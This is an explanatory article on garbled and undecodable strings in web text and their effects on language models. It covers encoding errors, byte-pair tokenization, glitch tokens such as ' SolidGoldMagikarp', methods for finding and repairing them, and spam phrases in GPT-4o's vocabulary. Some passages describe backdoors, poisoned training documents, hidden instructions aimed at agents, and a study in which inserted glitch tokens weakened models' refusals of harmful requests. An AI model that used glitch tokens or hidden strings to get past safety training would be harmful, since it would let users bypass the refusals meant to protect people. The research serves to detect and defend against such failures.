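# Unreadable character strings in web text and their effects on language models

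## How unreadable text reaches a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, most of it copied from the web. The web contains a lot of unreadable text, including garbled accented letters, characters that take up no space on the screen, enciphered messages, posts made of symbols, fragments of spam, and identifiers randomly generated by machines. Most of these strings have no noticeable effect on a model. A few become vocabulary entries that the model cannot handle, and a few carry messages that a person looking at the page would miss. Others, usually planted by someone, train a model to give a response that appears only when its input contains a particular string.

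People call such strings "undecodable", and they can mean four quite different things by it.

- **Invalid bytes.** A computer stores text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and an encoding is the rule that matches bytes to characters. Nearly all web pages use the encoding UTF-8. Some byte sequences break its rules, so no character corresponds to them.
- **Characters that display nothing.** These decode correctly. A person sees an empty spot, or no spot at all, while a program receives every character.
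- **Visible symbols with no known reading.** Unicode includes the signs of Linear A, a Bronze Age script that nobody has deciphered. A cipher without its key belongs here too, and so does a random identifier, which has no reading to find.
- **Tokens that the model cannot interpret.** A person may read the string with ease (it might be somebody's username), but the unit by which the model represents it never acquired a meaning.

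A string can have any one of these four problems without the other three, so a tool that deletes invalid bytes leaves invisible characters and strange usernames in place.

### Code points, bytes and damaged text

Almost all software uses the Unicode standard for text. Unicode gives every character a number, called its code point, written as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. For example, "A" is U+0041 and "é" is U+00E9. Version 18.0 brought the total to 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's September 2026 announcement, and the numbering has room for more than a million.

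Text files store code points as bytes, and UTF-8 uses one to four bytes for each. The opening bits of the first byte show how many bytes the character takes, and any later bytes begin with the bits 10.

| Code points | Bit pattern | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U+0000 to U+007F | 0xxxxxxx | A = 41 |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | é = C3 A9 |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | अ = E0 A4 85 |
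| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | 😀 = F0 9F 98 80 |

The number for "é", E9, is 11101001 in binary. The two-byte pattern has eleven free places, so the encoder pads the number to 00011101001, puts the first five bits into one byte and the other six into the next, and gets 11000011 10101001, which is C3 A9. If the program opening the file assumes Latin-1, an older encoding in which each of the 256 byte values stands for one character, it reads C3 as "Ã" and A9 as "©", and "café" appears as "cafÃ©". As ConceptNet's *Fixing common Unicode mistakes with Python after they've been made* (2016) explains, this mix-up turns every character outside the basic English set into two or three wrong ones.

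If the program then saves the wrongly decoded text as UTF-8, the file is valid because "Ã" and "©" are legitimate characters, so a check for invalid bytes won't catch the error. The damage is often reversible. ftfy, a repair tool that Robyn Speer designed, looks for patterns that almost certainly began as UTF-8 and undoes the wrong decoding.

Decoding Latin-1 text as UTF-8 loses more information than the reverse. An old Latin-1 page stores "é" as the single byte E9. In UTF-8, E9 begins a three-byte character, so the sequence is invalid if a space follows it. Most decoders then insert U+FFFD, the replacement character, which usually appears as a question mark in a black diamond. Since every kind of invalid byte becomes this same character, nobody can recover the original from it.

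The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, forbids decoders from discarding valid characters along with invalid bytes. For example, the bytes C2 41 42 must become one replacement character followed by "AB". The Consortium does not require a specific number of replacement characters for a longer invalid sequence. The bytes F0 80 80 41 may become either one or three replacement characters followed by "A", so two programs can turn the same damaged page into different strings.

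Besides wrong encodings, errors in reading scanned pages can damage text. The software confuses similar shapes, reading "rn" as "m" or the old long "ſ" as "f", and it may turn a smudge or a formula into a run of punctuation. Web pages also contain data that isn't text. A page's code can include an image encoded as thousands of letters and digits, and a server can mislabel a compressed file as text. Some documents use private-use code points, which Unicode reserves for characters that people define by private agreement. Without the original font, these characters have no agreed appearance or meaning.

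Invisible characters have deliberate uses, which the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes. The zero-width space marks where a line may break in Thai or Khmer, which have no visible spaces between words. The zero-width non-joiner keeps two neighbouring letters from connecting, as Persian spelling sometimes requires. Variation selectors choose among standard shapes of the preceding character. The tag characters, invisible counterparts of the basic English characters, originally labelled the language of a passage, a use the Consortium now discourages. Stripping all of these characters would damage some ordinary text.

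### How text becomes tokens

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Most current tokenizers use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding. All ten models in *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) use this method, with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 entries.

The procedure starts with single characters as tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens within words, merges the most frequent pair into a new token throughout the text, and repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size that the developers chose. Suppose the text consists of "at" three times, "hat" five times, "that" four times, and a meaningless identifier, "xqz", that one web page repeats six times.

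| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | Text afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | a t (3), h a t (5), t h a t (4), x q z (6) |
| 1 | a + t | 12 | at (3), h at (5), t h at (4), x q z (6) |
| 2 | h + at | 9 | at (3), hat (5), t hat (4), x q z (6) |
| 3 | x + q | 6 | at (3), hat (5), t hat (4), xq z (6) |
| 4 | xq + z | 6 | at (3), hat (5), t hat (4), xqz (6) |

(At step 3, "x + q" ties with "q + z", and the program picks the one on the left.) The identifier gets its own entry before the word "that" because it occurs six times and "that" occurs four times. The program counts occurrences regardless of what the text means or whether all six come from the same page.

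Merging adds entries to the vocabulary and never removes any, so "xq" stays in the vocabulary even though every "xq" in the text has become part of "xqz". *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls such leftover entries intermediate fragments.

The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them. For example, "hath" becomes "h at h" and then "hat h". Other entries, such as "h", "at" and "h", could spell the same text. Tang and colleagues call these alternatives equivalent tokenizations, and each one gives the model a different input. Real tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it, so "hat" with a leading space is a separate entry from "hat" without one. Developers also add some tokens by hand, such as a marker for the end of a document.

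The toy tokenizer fails on "chat" because it has no entry for "c". A tokenizer that starts from Unicode characters needs thousands of starting entries and still fails on rare characters it lacks. Starting from bytes avoids this problem. Every file is a sequence of bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so 256 starting entries cover any input, including broken UTF-8 if the decoder has not already replaced it. Other tokenizers keep characters as their main units and use single-byte tokens for anything outside the vocabulary, a method that Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, describe as byte fallback.

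Byte-level merging, however, ignores the boundaries between characters. Every letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three bytes in UTF-8, and many begin with E0 A4. That pair is common in Hindi text, so it merges early. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "अ", the bytes E0 A4 85. In cl100k_base, a vocabulary that OpenAI used for GPT-4, the letter splits into two tokens, E0 A4 and 85, neither of which is a character. If a model writes E0 A4 and then an English letter, the output is invalid UTF-8. Models can therefore produce undecodable text as well as receive it, and Firestone and colleagues prove that this is possible with any vocabulary that contains such fragments.

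### What the model learns about a token

The tokenizer passes the model a list of entry numbers. The model looks up an embedding for each one, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes everything else from these embeddings. It doesn't receive the tokens' spelling, so the embedding of "hat" records the letters "h", "a" and "t" only if training has put that information there.

Embeddings begin as more or less random values. During training, the model predicts each next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make the actual next token more likely. A token's input embedding gets a useful adjustment only when the token occurs in the text. According to Land and Bartolo, the embedding of a token that never occurs keeps its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers apply weight decay, a small, steady reduction of the model's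 numbers.

Models also need output embeddings, with which they score every vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next position. A token missing from the training text does change here, because it is the wrong answer every time and each step pushes its score down. Absent tokens all get much the same push, and their output embeddings drift in a common direction. (Some models use one table for both purposes.)

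An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. Such tokens are the most common cause of glitch tokens, which make a model fail at simple tasks such as repeating a string.

Language models are trained in two main stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses mostly web text and produces a model that can continue almost any passage. Post-training uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of example answers, ratings of the model's replies, and tasks whose outcome a program can check. It turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that browses, runs code and takes other actions.

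### From a web page to a trained model

To collect text for a language model, a program called a crawler follows links and stores the bytes it receives, along with the encoding each server declares. An extraction program then decodes the bytes, discards menus, scripts and layout code, and keeps what looks like the main text. If the declared encoding is wrong, "é" turns into "Ã©" or a replacement character during decoding. Many extractors work from the page's code rather than its appearance on screen, so they can let through invisible characters and sometimes sentences that the page's styling hides from visitors.

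Filtering comes next. Developers remove duplicates, pages in unwanted languages, and pages with too few words or too many symbols, and they may discard whatever a quality-scoring program rates poorly. Some also apply normalisation, the rewriting of equivalent or similar characters into one standard form. A random identifier on a page of symbols will probably go. The same identifier in the middle of a decent article has a much better chance, because many filters judge whole pages. (How much planted text survives is a matter for measurement.)

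Developers train the tokenizer and fix its vocabulary using a body of text. They then convert the training collection into token numbers and pretrain the model on them.

The tokenizer and the model can be trained on different text. Developers usually train the tokenizer on a smaller collection, and they may tighten their filters after the vocabulary is fixed. They may also reuse an existing tokenizer. Land and Bartolo note that GPT-J, an openly released model, and Microsoft's Phi-2 both use the tokenizer from OpenAI's GPT-2 but were trained on their own data. By contrast, the developers of GPT-NeoX trained its tokenizer and model on the same dataset.

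In the toy example, suppose the tokenizer's training text includes the page full of "xqz", but a filter removes the page before the model is trained. The vocabulary then holds two entries, "xq" and "xqz", that never occur in the model's training text. When a user types "xqz", the tokenizer still produces that entry, and the model has to use an embedding that was never trained.

### Hidden messages, backdoors and the time at which a string acts

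A covert channel passes information through something its designers did not intend for communication, such as the choice between two equivalent space characters. Steganography hides a message inside innocent-looking material, here a cover text, so that an ordinary reader does not suspect there is a message. Encryption hides the content of a message but not its existence.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a string or a circumstance, such as a certain date. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

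Some strings affect a model when it reads them as input. If an agent opens a web page with hidden instructions, those instructions can influence it for as long as they remain in its input. A new conversation doesn't contain them, and the agent's operator can remove suspicious characters before the model receives the text. An attacker needs no access to the training data and can try again within minutes.

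Other strings affect a model because it was trained on them. A poisoned document is one planted to change what a model does. It has to get through the crawl, text extraction and filters, and the attacker may wait months for the result. If it works, the change is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the model carries it and deleting the web page afterwards does not remove it.

A backdoor depends on both training and reading, since poisoned documents install it during training and the trigger activates it when the model reads it. A glitch token also depends on both, but it results from a gap in training and can arise without anyone intending it. An operator can prevent either effect without retraining the model by blocking the trigger or glitch token at the input, but only if someone has already discovered which string to block.

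## SolidGoldMagikarp and other tokens that models cannot repeat

The best-known glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found it by accident at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, while working on a way to search for inputs that make a language model produce a chosen word. The search moves through embedding space, so they wanted to know whether tokens with related meanings lie close together there. To check, they used k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups and computes each group's average position, or centroid.

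Related tokens mostly fell into the same group. But when the two researchers looked up the token nearest each centroid, they kept getting the same few strings, such as " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which were unrelated to the group and usually didn't belong to it. The embeddings of these strings were close to the average for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share, and were not the smallest, as the researchers had first guessed. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from this average, while the mean distance for all of GPT-J's tokens was 1.003, according to Rumbelow and Watkins's *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023).

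### Asking the models to repeat the strings

The researchers learned little from web searches, so they tried the strings on ChatGPT, which couldn't repeat them. It returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and "Followers" for " Smartstocks". For most of the others, it printed an opening quotation mark and stopped.

Rumbelow and Watkins then tested the whole vocabulary by asking davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to repeat each token. A program discarded the tokens that the model repeated, which left a few thousand. The researchers gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it repeated most of them, leaving 374. They called about 241 of these "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". These fragments rarely occur outside longer words, and ChatGPT could produce them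 with some coaxing. The other 133 tokens caused worse failures, and later discoveries brought that list to 141.

The output of davinci-instruct-beta was stranger than ChatGPT's. It included evasions ("I can't hear you"), insults, unrelated words spelled out, and sometimes a different glitch token. It also varied between runs, although the researchers had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. At that setting, the model should always choose its top-scoring token and so give the same answer each time. But for " guiActiveUn" it produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. They guess that several continuations had nearly equal scores, so tiny rounding errors decided between them.

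The wording of a request was enough to make GPT-3 describe itself in grand terms, although some readers saw a hidden personality in its responses to glitch tokens. One commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp II* gave GPT-3 a list of the tokens and described it as the coded language of some unknown thing, and GPT-3 claimed to be "a powerful being". When the commenter sent the same request without any tokens, GPT-3 described itself as a sentient being striving to reach its potential.

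Another exchange under the same post shows that the failure depends on the token rather than the letters. When a reader asked ChatGPT to repeat "rawdownload" in quotation marks, it returned "LL". Without the quotation marks, it repeated the string correctly. The tokenizer encodes the string as a single glitch token when it directly follows a quotation mark, but splits it into two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download", when it follows a space.

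LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* dates the first post to 5 February 2023. By 14 February, OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT, but its GPT-3 models still failed. In June, GPT-4 still misread " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" (Willison, 2023).

### Where the strings came from

Six of the strings are whole or partial usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. Its chart of the most active counters included SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo and davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts there by Willison's count.

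Watkins and Rumbelow's *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) traces most of the other tokens to their sources. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "quickShip" occur in the page code of an online shop selling a dress. "PsyNetMessage" comes from logs of the game Rocket League, and "ForgeModLoader" from Minecraft. Ten tokens come from the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program. Another group comes from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game, and seems to include three tokens from a level sponsored by an ice cream chain. Nobody found a source for "?????-?????-".

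Damaged text also produced some of the entries. The vocabulary contains "ÃÂ" repeated to lengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters. Text fills with these two letters when its UTF-8 bytes are misread as Latin-1 and re-encoded several times. The lengths double because byte-pair encoding merges two identical tokens into one that is twice as long.

These origins are inferences from web searches, which show where a string occurs today but not whether the same page was in the tokenizer's training text. The evidence is better for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, because its developers published their tokenizer's training text. Land and Bartolo searched it and found that a single document could be responsible for several tokens. One Java file, written to demonstrate very long variable names, repeated a run of mock Latin so often that pieces of it became tokens. A list of Wordle solutions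 sorted by dialect put "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German, into the vocabulary.

### From a frequent username to an untrained embedding

The usernames probably have the same history as the made-up identifier "xqz". Their owners posted so often that the names were frequent in the tokenizer's training text and became vocabulary entries. The model was then trained on different text, from which a filter may have removed posts containing only a number, and this training barely changed the entries' embeddings.

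Rumbelow and Watkins offered a version of this as a "possible, partial explanation", and later counts support it. *Glitch Token Catalog*, a LessWrong post, reports how many of 20,610 files in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, contained each token. Most of the known glitch tokens were rare there, with some exceptions. The "merely confused" fragments are a different case, because a fragment like "ignty" is part of a common word, "sovereignty", and so can have a good embedding and still be hard to produce alone.

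Distance from the average embedding was a poor way to find such tokens. In the small GPT-2 model they were unusually close to the average, and in GPT2-xl, the largest, they were unusually far from it. Each model uses the same table for input and output embeddings, so this design choice can't explain the difference. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* suggests that the models may have started with different random values.

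### Finding under-trained tokens in a model's weights

Land and Bartolo developed the first systematic method for finding tokens that models cannot repeat in 2024. It begins by separating ordinary tokens from partial UTF-8 sequences (such as the E0 A4 of Devanagari), special tokens (the markers that developers define) and unreachable tokens. The tokenizer never produces an unreachable token, so turning one into text and tokenizing that text again gives different tokens. Cohere's Command R has over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, which its developers added by hand. The method leaves out partial sequences and unreachable tokens because a program can't easily put them in a test prompt.

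The next step gives each remaining token a score, or indicator, computed from its embedding. In a model with separate input and output tables, the indicator is the length of the input embedding x, a list of n numbers:

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

An unusually small length suggests an under-trained token, since weight decay shrinks unused embeddings. In a model with one shared table, the indicator measures how closely a token follows the common direction in which absent tokens drift. It needs m tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders or the bytes F5 to FF, which never occur in UTF-8. If r₁ to rₘ are their output embeddings, their average u and the score d of a token with output embedding e are:

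u = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

d = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

Here e · u is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in e and u. In a simplified example with two numbers per embedding, u is (3, 4), which has length 5. A token at (6, 8) has length 10 and e · u = 18 + 32 = 50, so d = 1 − 50/(10 × 5) = 0, and it points the same way as the unused tokens. A token at (4, −3) has e · u = 12 − 12 = 0, so d = 1.

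Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary. They used three prompts that make repetition almost unavoidable: a long run of identical copying examples, a series of questions about what a phrase means, and the token written over and over. The model continued each prompt for three tokens. If the tested token's probability stayed below 1% at every position for all three prompts, they counted the token as confirmed.

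For OLMo v1.7, an open model, the researchers also had counts of how often each token occurred in the first pass through the training data. The indicators followed those counts closely across ten orders of magnitude, which is the most direct evidence for the under-training explanation. The researchers also used OLMo to check the 2% cut-off. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, while testing only the top 2% confirmed 175, so the cut-off missed about 8% of the confirmed tokens.

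| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | 50,295 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

The low count for GPT-NeoX fits the explanation, since its tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset. OLMo uses that tokenizer but was trained on other data, and its count was 175. GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, likewise have more under-trained tokens than GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed as under-trained in those two but not in GPT-2. The vocabulary isn't the only factor, though, because Gemma 2B has four times as many under-trained tokens as Gemma 7B. The figure for Qwen1.5 is probably too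 low, because 83% of the tokens tested failed and there were likely more beyond the cut-off.

Outsiders can't inspect the embeddings of closed models, so Land and Bartolo asked these models to reformat a list of strings in a Python program without changing the strings. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o got many of the suspect strings wrong. GPT-4o's new vocabulary introduced new problem tokens, some from Chinese advertisements. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 failed on some candidates from its own tokenizer, but none of these affected Claude 3. Willison (2025) described glitch tokens in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1, including " Nameeee", which the models mistook for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

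Developers can catch many of these tokens early. Land and Bartolo recommend processing text the same way when training the tokenizer, training the model and handling users' input, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. They also suggest limiting how much one document can contribute to a merge, which would have kept the mock Latin out of StarCoder2's vocabulary.

### Why the counts from 2026 are so much higher

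*GlitchPatch* (Tang et al., October 2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten models on three tasks: repeating the string, spelling it, and counting its characters. It classed an entry as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three. It found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, or 17.17% of the vocabulary, and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model from Alibaba, or 11.86%.

The Llama figure is about 40 times the 556 that the earlier method found in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The two studies measured different things, so the gap doesn't show that models got worse. The 2024 study tested only the top 2% of tokens, so it could not have reported 17%. It gave the model many examples to copy and counted a failure only when the model gave the right token almost no probability, whereas the 2026 study gave one instruction and required an exact answer. The 2026 study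 tested spelling and counting, which are harder than copying because the model doesn't receive a token's letters. It also included the partial UTF-8 sequences that the 2024 study left out.

When tested on repetition alone, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 11,733 entries, about 9%. Most of the 2026 glitch tokens are probably much milder than " SolidGoldMagikarp" was. The researchers tested Qwen3.8-27B on each of its glitch tokens with twelve further prompts, and the model passed at least one for all but about 0.1% of the tokens that can be spelled with other tokens. A few of the twelve can be passed by guessing, such as whether a string's length lies in a certain range. Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same vocabulary as the 8B model, had only 15,878 failures, so the count partly reflects a model's general ability.

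### Repairing a glitch token

Stopping the tokenizer from producing a glitch token can break other words. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, and deleting the merge that creates it would make the tokenizer use smaller pieces that the model handles well. But the tokenizer also builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", so without the merge "Infrastructure" becomes three tokens, and the model fails on a word it used to handle.

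Tang and colleagues measured the effect of deleting the final merge of every glitch token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed 36.82% of the 22,026 glitch tokens, leaving about 13,900, but it also broke 9.73% of the 106,230 normal tokens, adding about 10,300 new glitch tokens. The share of glitch tokens therefore rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8-27B, it rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

Their own repair, local retokenization, does not change the merges. The tokenizer converts the text as usual, and a second program then replaces the entry number of each known glitch token with the numbers of normal tokens that spell the same bytes. The program replaces "rastructure" but not "Infrastructure", because only the fragment's number is on its list.

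The right substitute differs from token to token, and the researchers choose it in advance. They treat every normal entry that matches part of the string as a possible step and look for sequences of steps from its beginning to its end. A quick score based on how often each piece and each neighbouring pair fails reduces the options to eight. The model then attempts twelve prompts with each option that passes three basic checks, and the option receives the score

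U = F/12 − 2 × B/P − 0.02 × A/8

where P is the number of prompts that the original token passed, F the number of failures that the substitute fixes, B the number of successes that it breaks, and A the number of tokens that it adds. Suppose the original passes four prompts, and a substitute adding two tokens fixes six of the eight failures. If it breaks nothing, U = 0.5 − 0 − 0.005 = 0.495. If it breaks one of the four successes, U = 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005 = −0.005. The best substitute must score above 0.05 and pass four new prompts, or the original token stays.

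Across the ten models, this fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, and the average share of glitch tokens fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token got worse, because input without a listed token reaches the model unchanged. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of glitch tokens have no substitute because they are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can spell.

Earlier repairs work inside the model. GlitchProber corrects the model's intermediate calculations while it runs. GlitchEdit mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbouring tokens, and GlitchCleaner trains a small extra component that switches on when a glitch token appears. Tang and colleagues compared all four.

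| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed (mean) | Normal tokens broken (ten models) | Preparation (mean hours) | Added running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 | under 0.1% |

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced GlitchPatch, the winning method. Its substitutes were chosen using the same kinds of task that measured success, though with different wording. Its lead was smaller on other tasks. On answering questions about a named thing, copying a sentence and completing code, GlitchPatch averaged 67.8% and GlitchCleaner 57.9%, against 45.2% without any repair. Even 713 broken tokens are few compared with the roughly 1.6 million normal ones. The practical advantage of GlitchPatch is that a company can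 add or remove it without changing the model, but the company must rebuild the list of substitutes whenever it changes the model's weights.

### Reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, citing one user report for each. The one for GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an endless repetition loop, which can have causes other than a bad vocabulary entry.

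Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) describes a different problem, in which a message tells Claude to look at something below and then ends in a dash. Claude responded with strange, unrelated text. Hruss at first suspected a leak of other users' prompts, but later concluded that the model was completing what looked like an unfinished message, as a model does after pretraining alone. When the message mentioned a story or a mathematical proof, Claude wrote one. In Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), a blogger sent the model punctuation 649 times and relays the same explanation for its replies to a row of spaced dashes. Some of those replies began with a colon, in the middle of a sentence. The effect is not fully reliable, and the first attempt in *What Claude saw below* got only a remark that nothing had arrived.

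Dashes and everyday words are among the most common strings in any training text, so under-training can't explain this behaviour. The vocabulary test of open models such as Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4 is better evidence that glitch tokens still exist in 2026.

### Harm beyond a wrong answer

Most of the demonstrated harm is wrong output. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, described a game about building forts. A program that passes usernames, product codes or variable names through a model could store such a mistake without anyone noticing. In five models, 70.7% of the sampled glitch tokens caused at least one failure in answering a question, copying a sentence or completing code. Splitting the same text into different tokens raised average accuracy by 22.6 percentage points, so the original tokens were responsible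 for at least that much of the lost accuracy.

The problem occurs much less often in ordinary use. About 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained a glitch token, as did 7.6% of a set of programming problems. GlitchPatch altered the input 489 times across ten models and changed the result seven times, improving it five times and worsening it twice.

Land and Bartolo also warned that such tokens might help people get around a model's safety training. Tang and colleagues tested this by inserting glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of the requests, compared with 6.1% of the same requests when GlitchPatch was on. The tokens therefore do seem to weaken refusals, though an attacker would have to insert them on purpose. GPT-5.6-Terra judged which responses were unsafe and agreed with human judges 93% of the time.

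## Chinese spam phrases in OpenAI's token vocabulary

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, came with a new vocabulary, o200k_base. It has about 200,000 entries, twice as many as GPT-4's, and many of the additions are for languages other than English. *The Invisible Upgrade* reports that a 691-character paragraph of Gujarati took 1,153 tokens with GPT-4's vocabulary and 260 with the newer one. However, the new entries for Chinese include hundreds of phrases advertising gambling and pornography sites.

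Several tokens contain the slogan 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day"). Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a tokenizer can treat a run of characters as one word and merge an entire phrase into a single token. Most long merges don't happen because ordinary writers vary their wording, but spammers paste the same phrase over and over. The vocabulary also contains 微信里的天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day in WeChat") and versions of the slogan with a stray character at one end, such as 天天中彩票能.

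Spam also appears on legitimate pages. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese news page in mC4, a public collection of multilingual web text. Most of the page is normal, but spam fills the top and bottom, and the lottery game name 大发快三 appears 67 times.

### Counting the polluted tokens

Zhang and colleagues call a Chinese token polluted if its content is undesirable, uncommon or useless. A team of twelve native speakers, six of them with doctorates, labelled the Chinese tokens in o200k_base. When a token's meaning was unclear, they searched for it on Google and checked whether at least three of the first five results were gambling or adult sites.

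Among tokens of three or more characters, the team labelled 773 (46.6%) as polluted. Of these, 459 were about gambling and 219 were adult content. The rest were phrases from video sites and unofficial game servers, and oddities such as "leave something for the master". Pollution is less common among shorter tokens, and in a set of 3,920 Chinese tokens that includes shorter ones, 912 (23%) were polluted.

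The researchers then trained a language model on these labels and used it to check other vocabularies, giving it ten Google results for each token.

| Vocabulary | Polluted long Chinese tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM4 (Zhipu AI) | 19 | 0.25% |
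| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.77% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 (Google) | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

The smaller counts include some harmless phrases. Qwen's 48 phrases include the name of iQiYi, a large streaming service, and GLM4's 19 include "League of Legends" and "sexual disease".

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's count of zero polluted tokens may indicate clean training text, but it could simply reflect how few long Chinese tokens the vocabulary has. Llama 3's vocabulary contains GPT-4's roughly 100,000 entries plus 28,000 others. If Llama 3's six polluted tokens are 5.77% of its long Chinese tokens, it has about 104 long Chinese tokens, and GPT-4 can't have more.

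### Explaining and repeating the phrases

The researchers asked OpenAI's models to explain each token and to repeat it. DeepSeek-V3, whose vocabulary lacks GPT-4o's polluted tokens, judged the explanations. A repetition counted as correct only if every character matched.

| Model | Explained: normal | Explained: polluted | Repeated: normal | Repeated: polluted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
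| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o3-mini | 89.0% | 30.7% | 89.6% | 33.1% |

GPT-4-turbo uses the older vocabulary, which splits each phrase into several smaller tokens, so it can copy the phrases. Its perfect repetition score shows that the characters themselves aren't the problem. But it scored about 14 percentage points lower at explaining the polluted phrases than the normal ones. Some of the phrases are obscure no matter how they are tokenized, which probably accounts for part of GPT-4o's 44-point drop.

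Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace GPT-4o's errors in Chinese to a vocabulary that OpenAI built independently of the model's training data, which is the usual cause of glitch tokens. Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the phrases were plentiful in pretraining but absent from post-training. They suggest that the model learned to associate the spam phrases with one another, so one in the input tends to produce a different one in the output. Their evidence is the mC4 news page, which shows that the phrases occur together on the web but not that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on such pages.

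### Which OpenAI models still use the vocabulary

OpenAI kept o200k_base for o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. It used the same merges for gpt-oss, two open-weight models released in August 2025. According to docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.2.0* (2026), the documentation of a third-party tokenizer, only the special tokens differ.

The evidence for 2026 is less direct. OpenAI publishes its vocabularies in a software library, tiktoken, and the change notes for versions 0.12 and 0.13 (GitHub, 2026) mention no new ones. In August, *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026) still used o200k_base as the example. A third-party tokenizer, *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0* (docs.rs), lists GPT-5.4 as supported, so that model probably uses o200k_base too.

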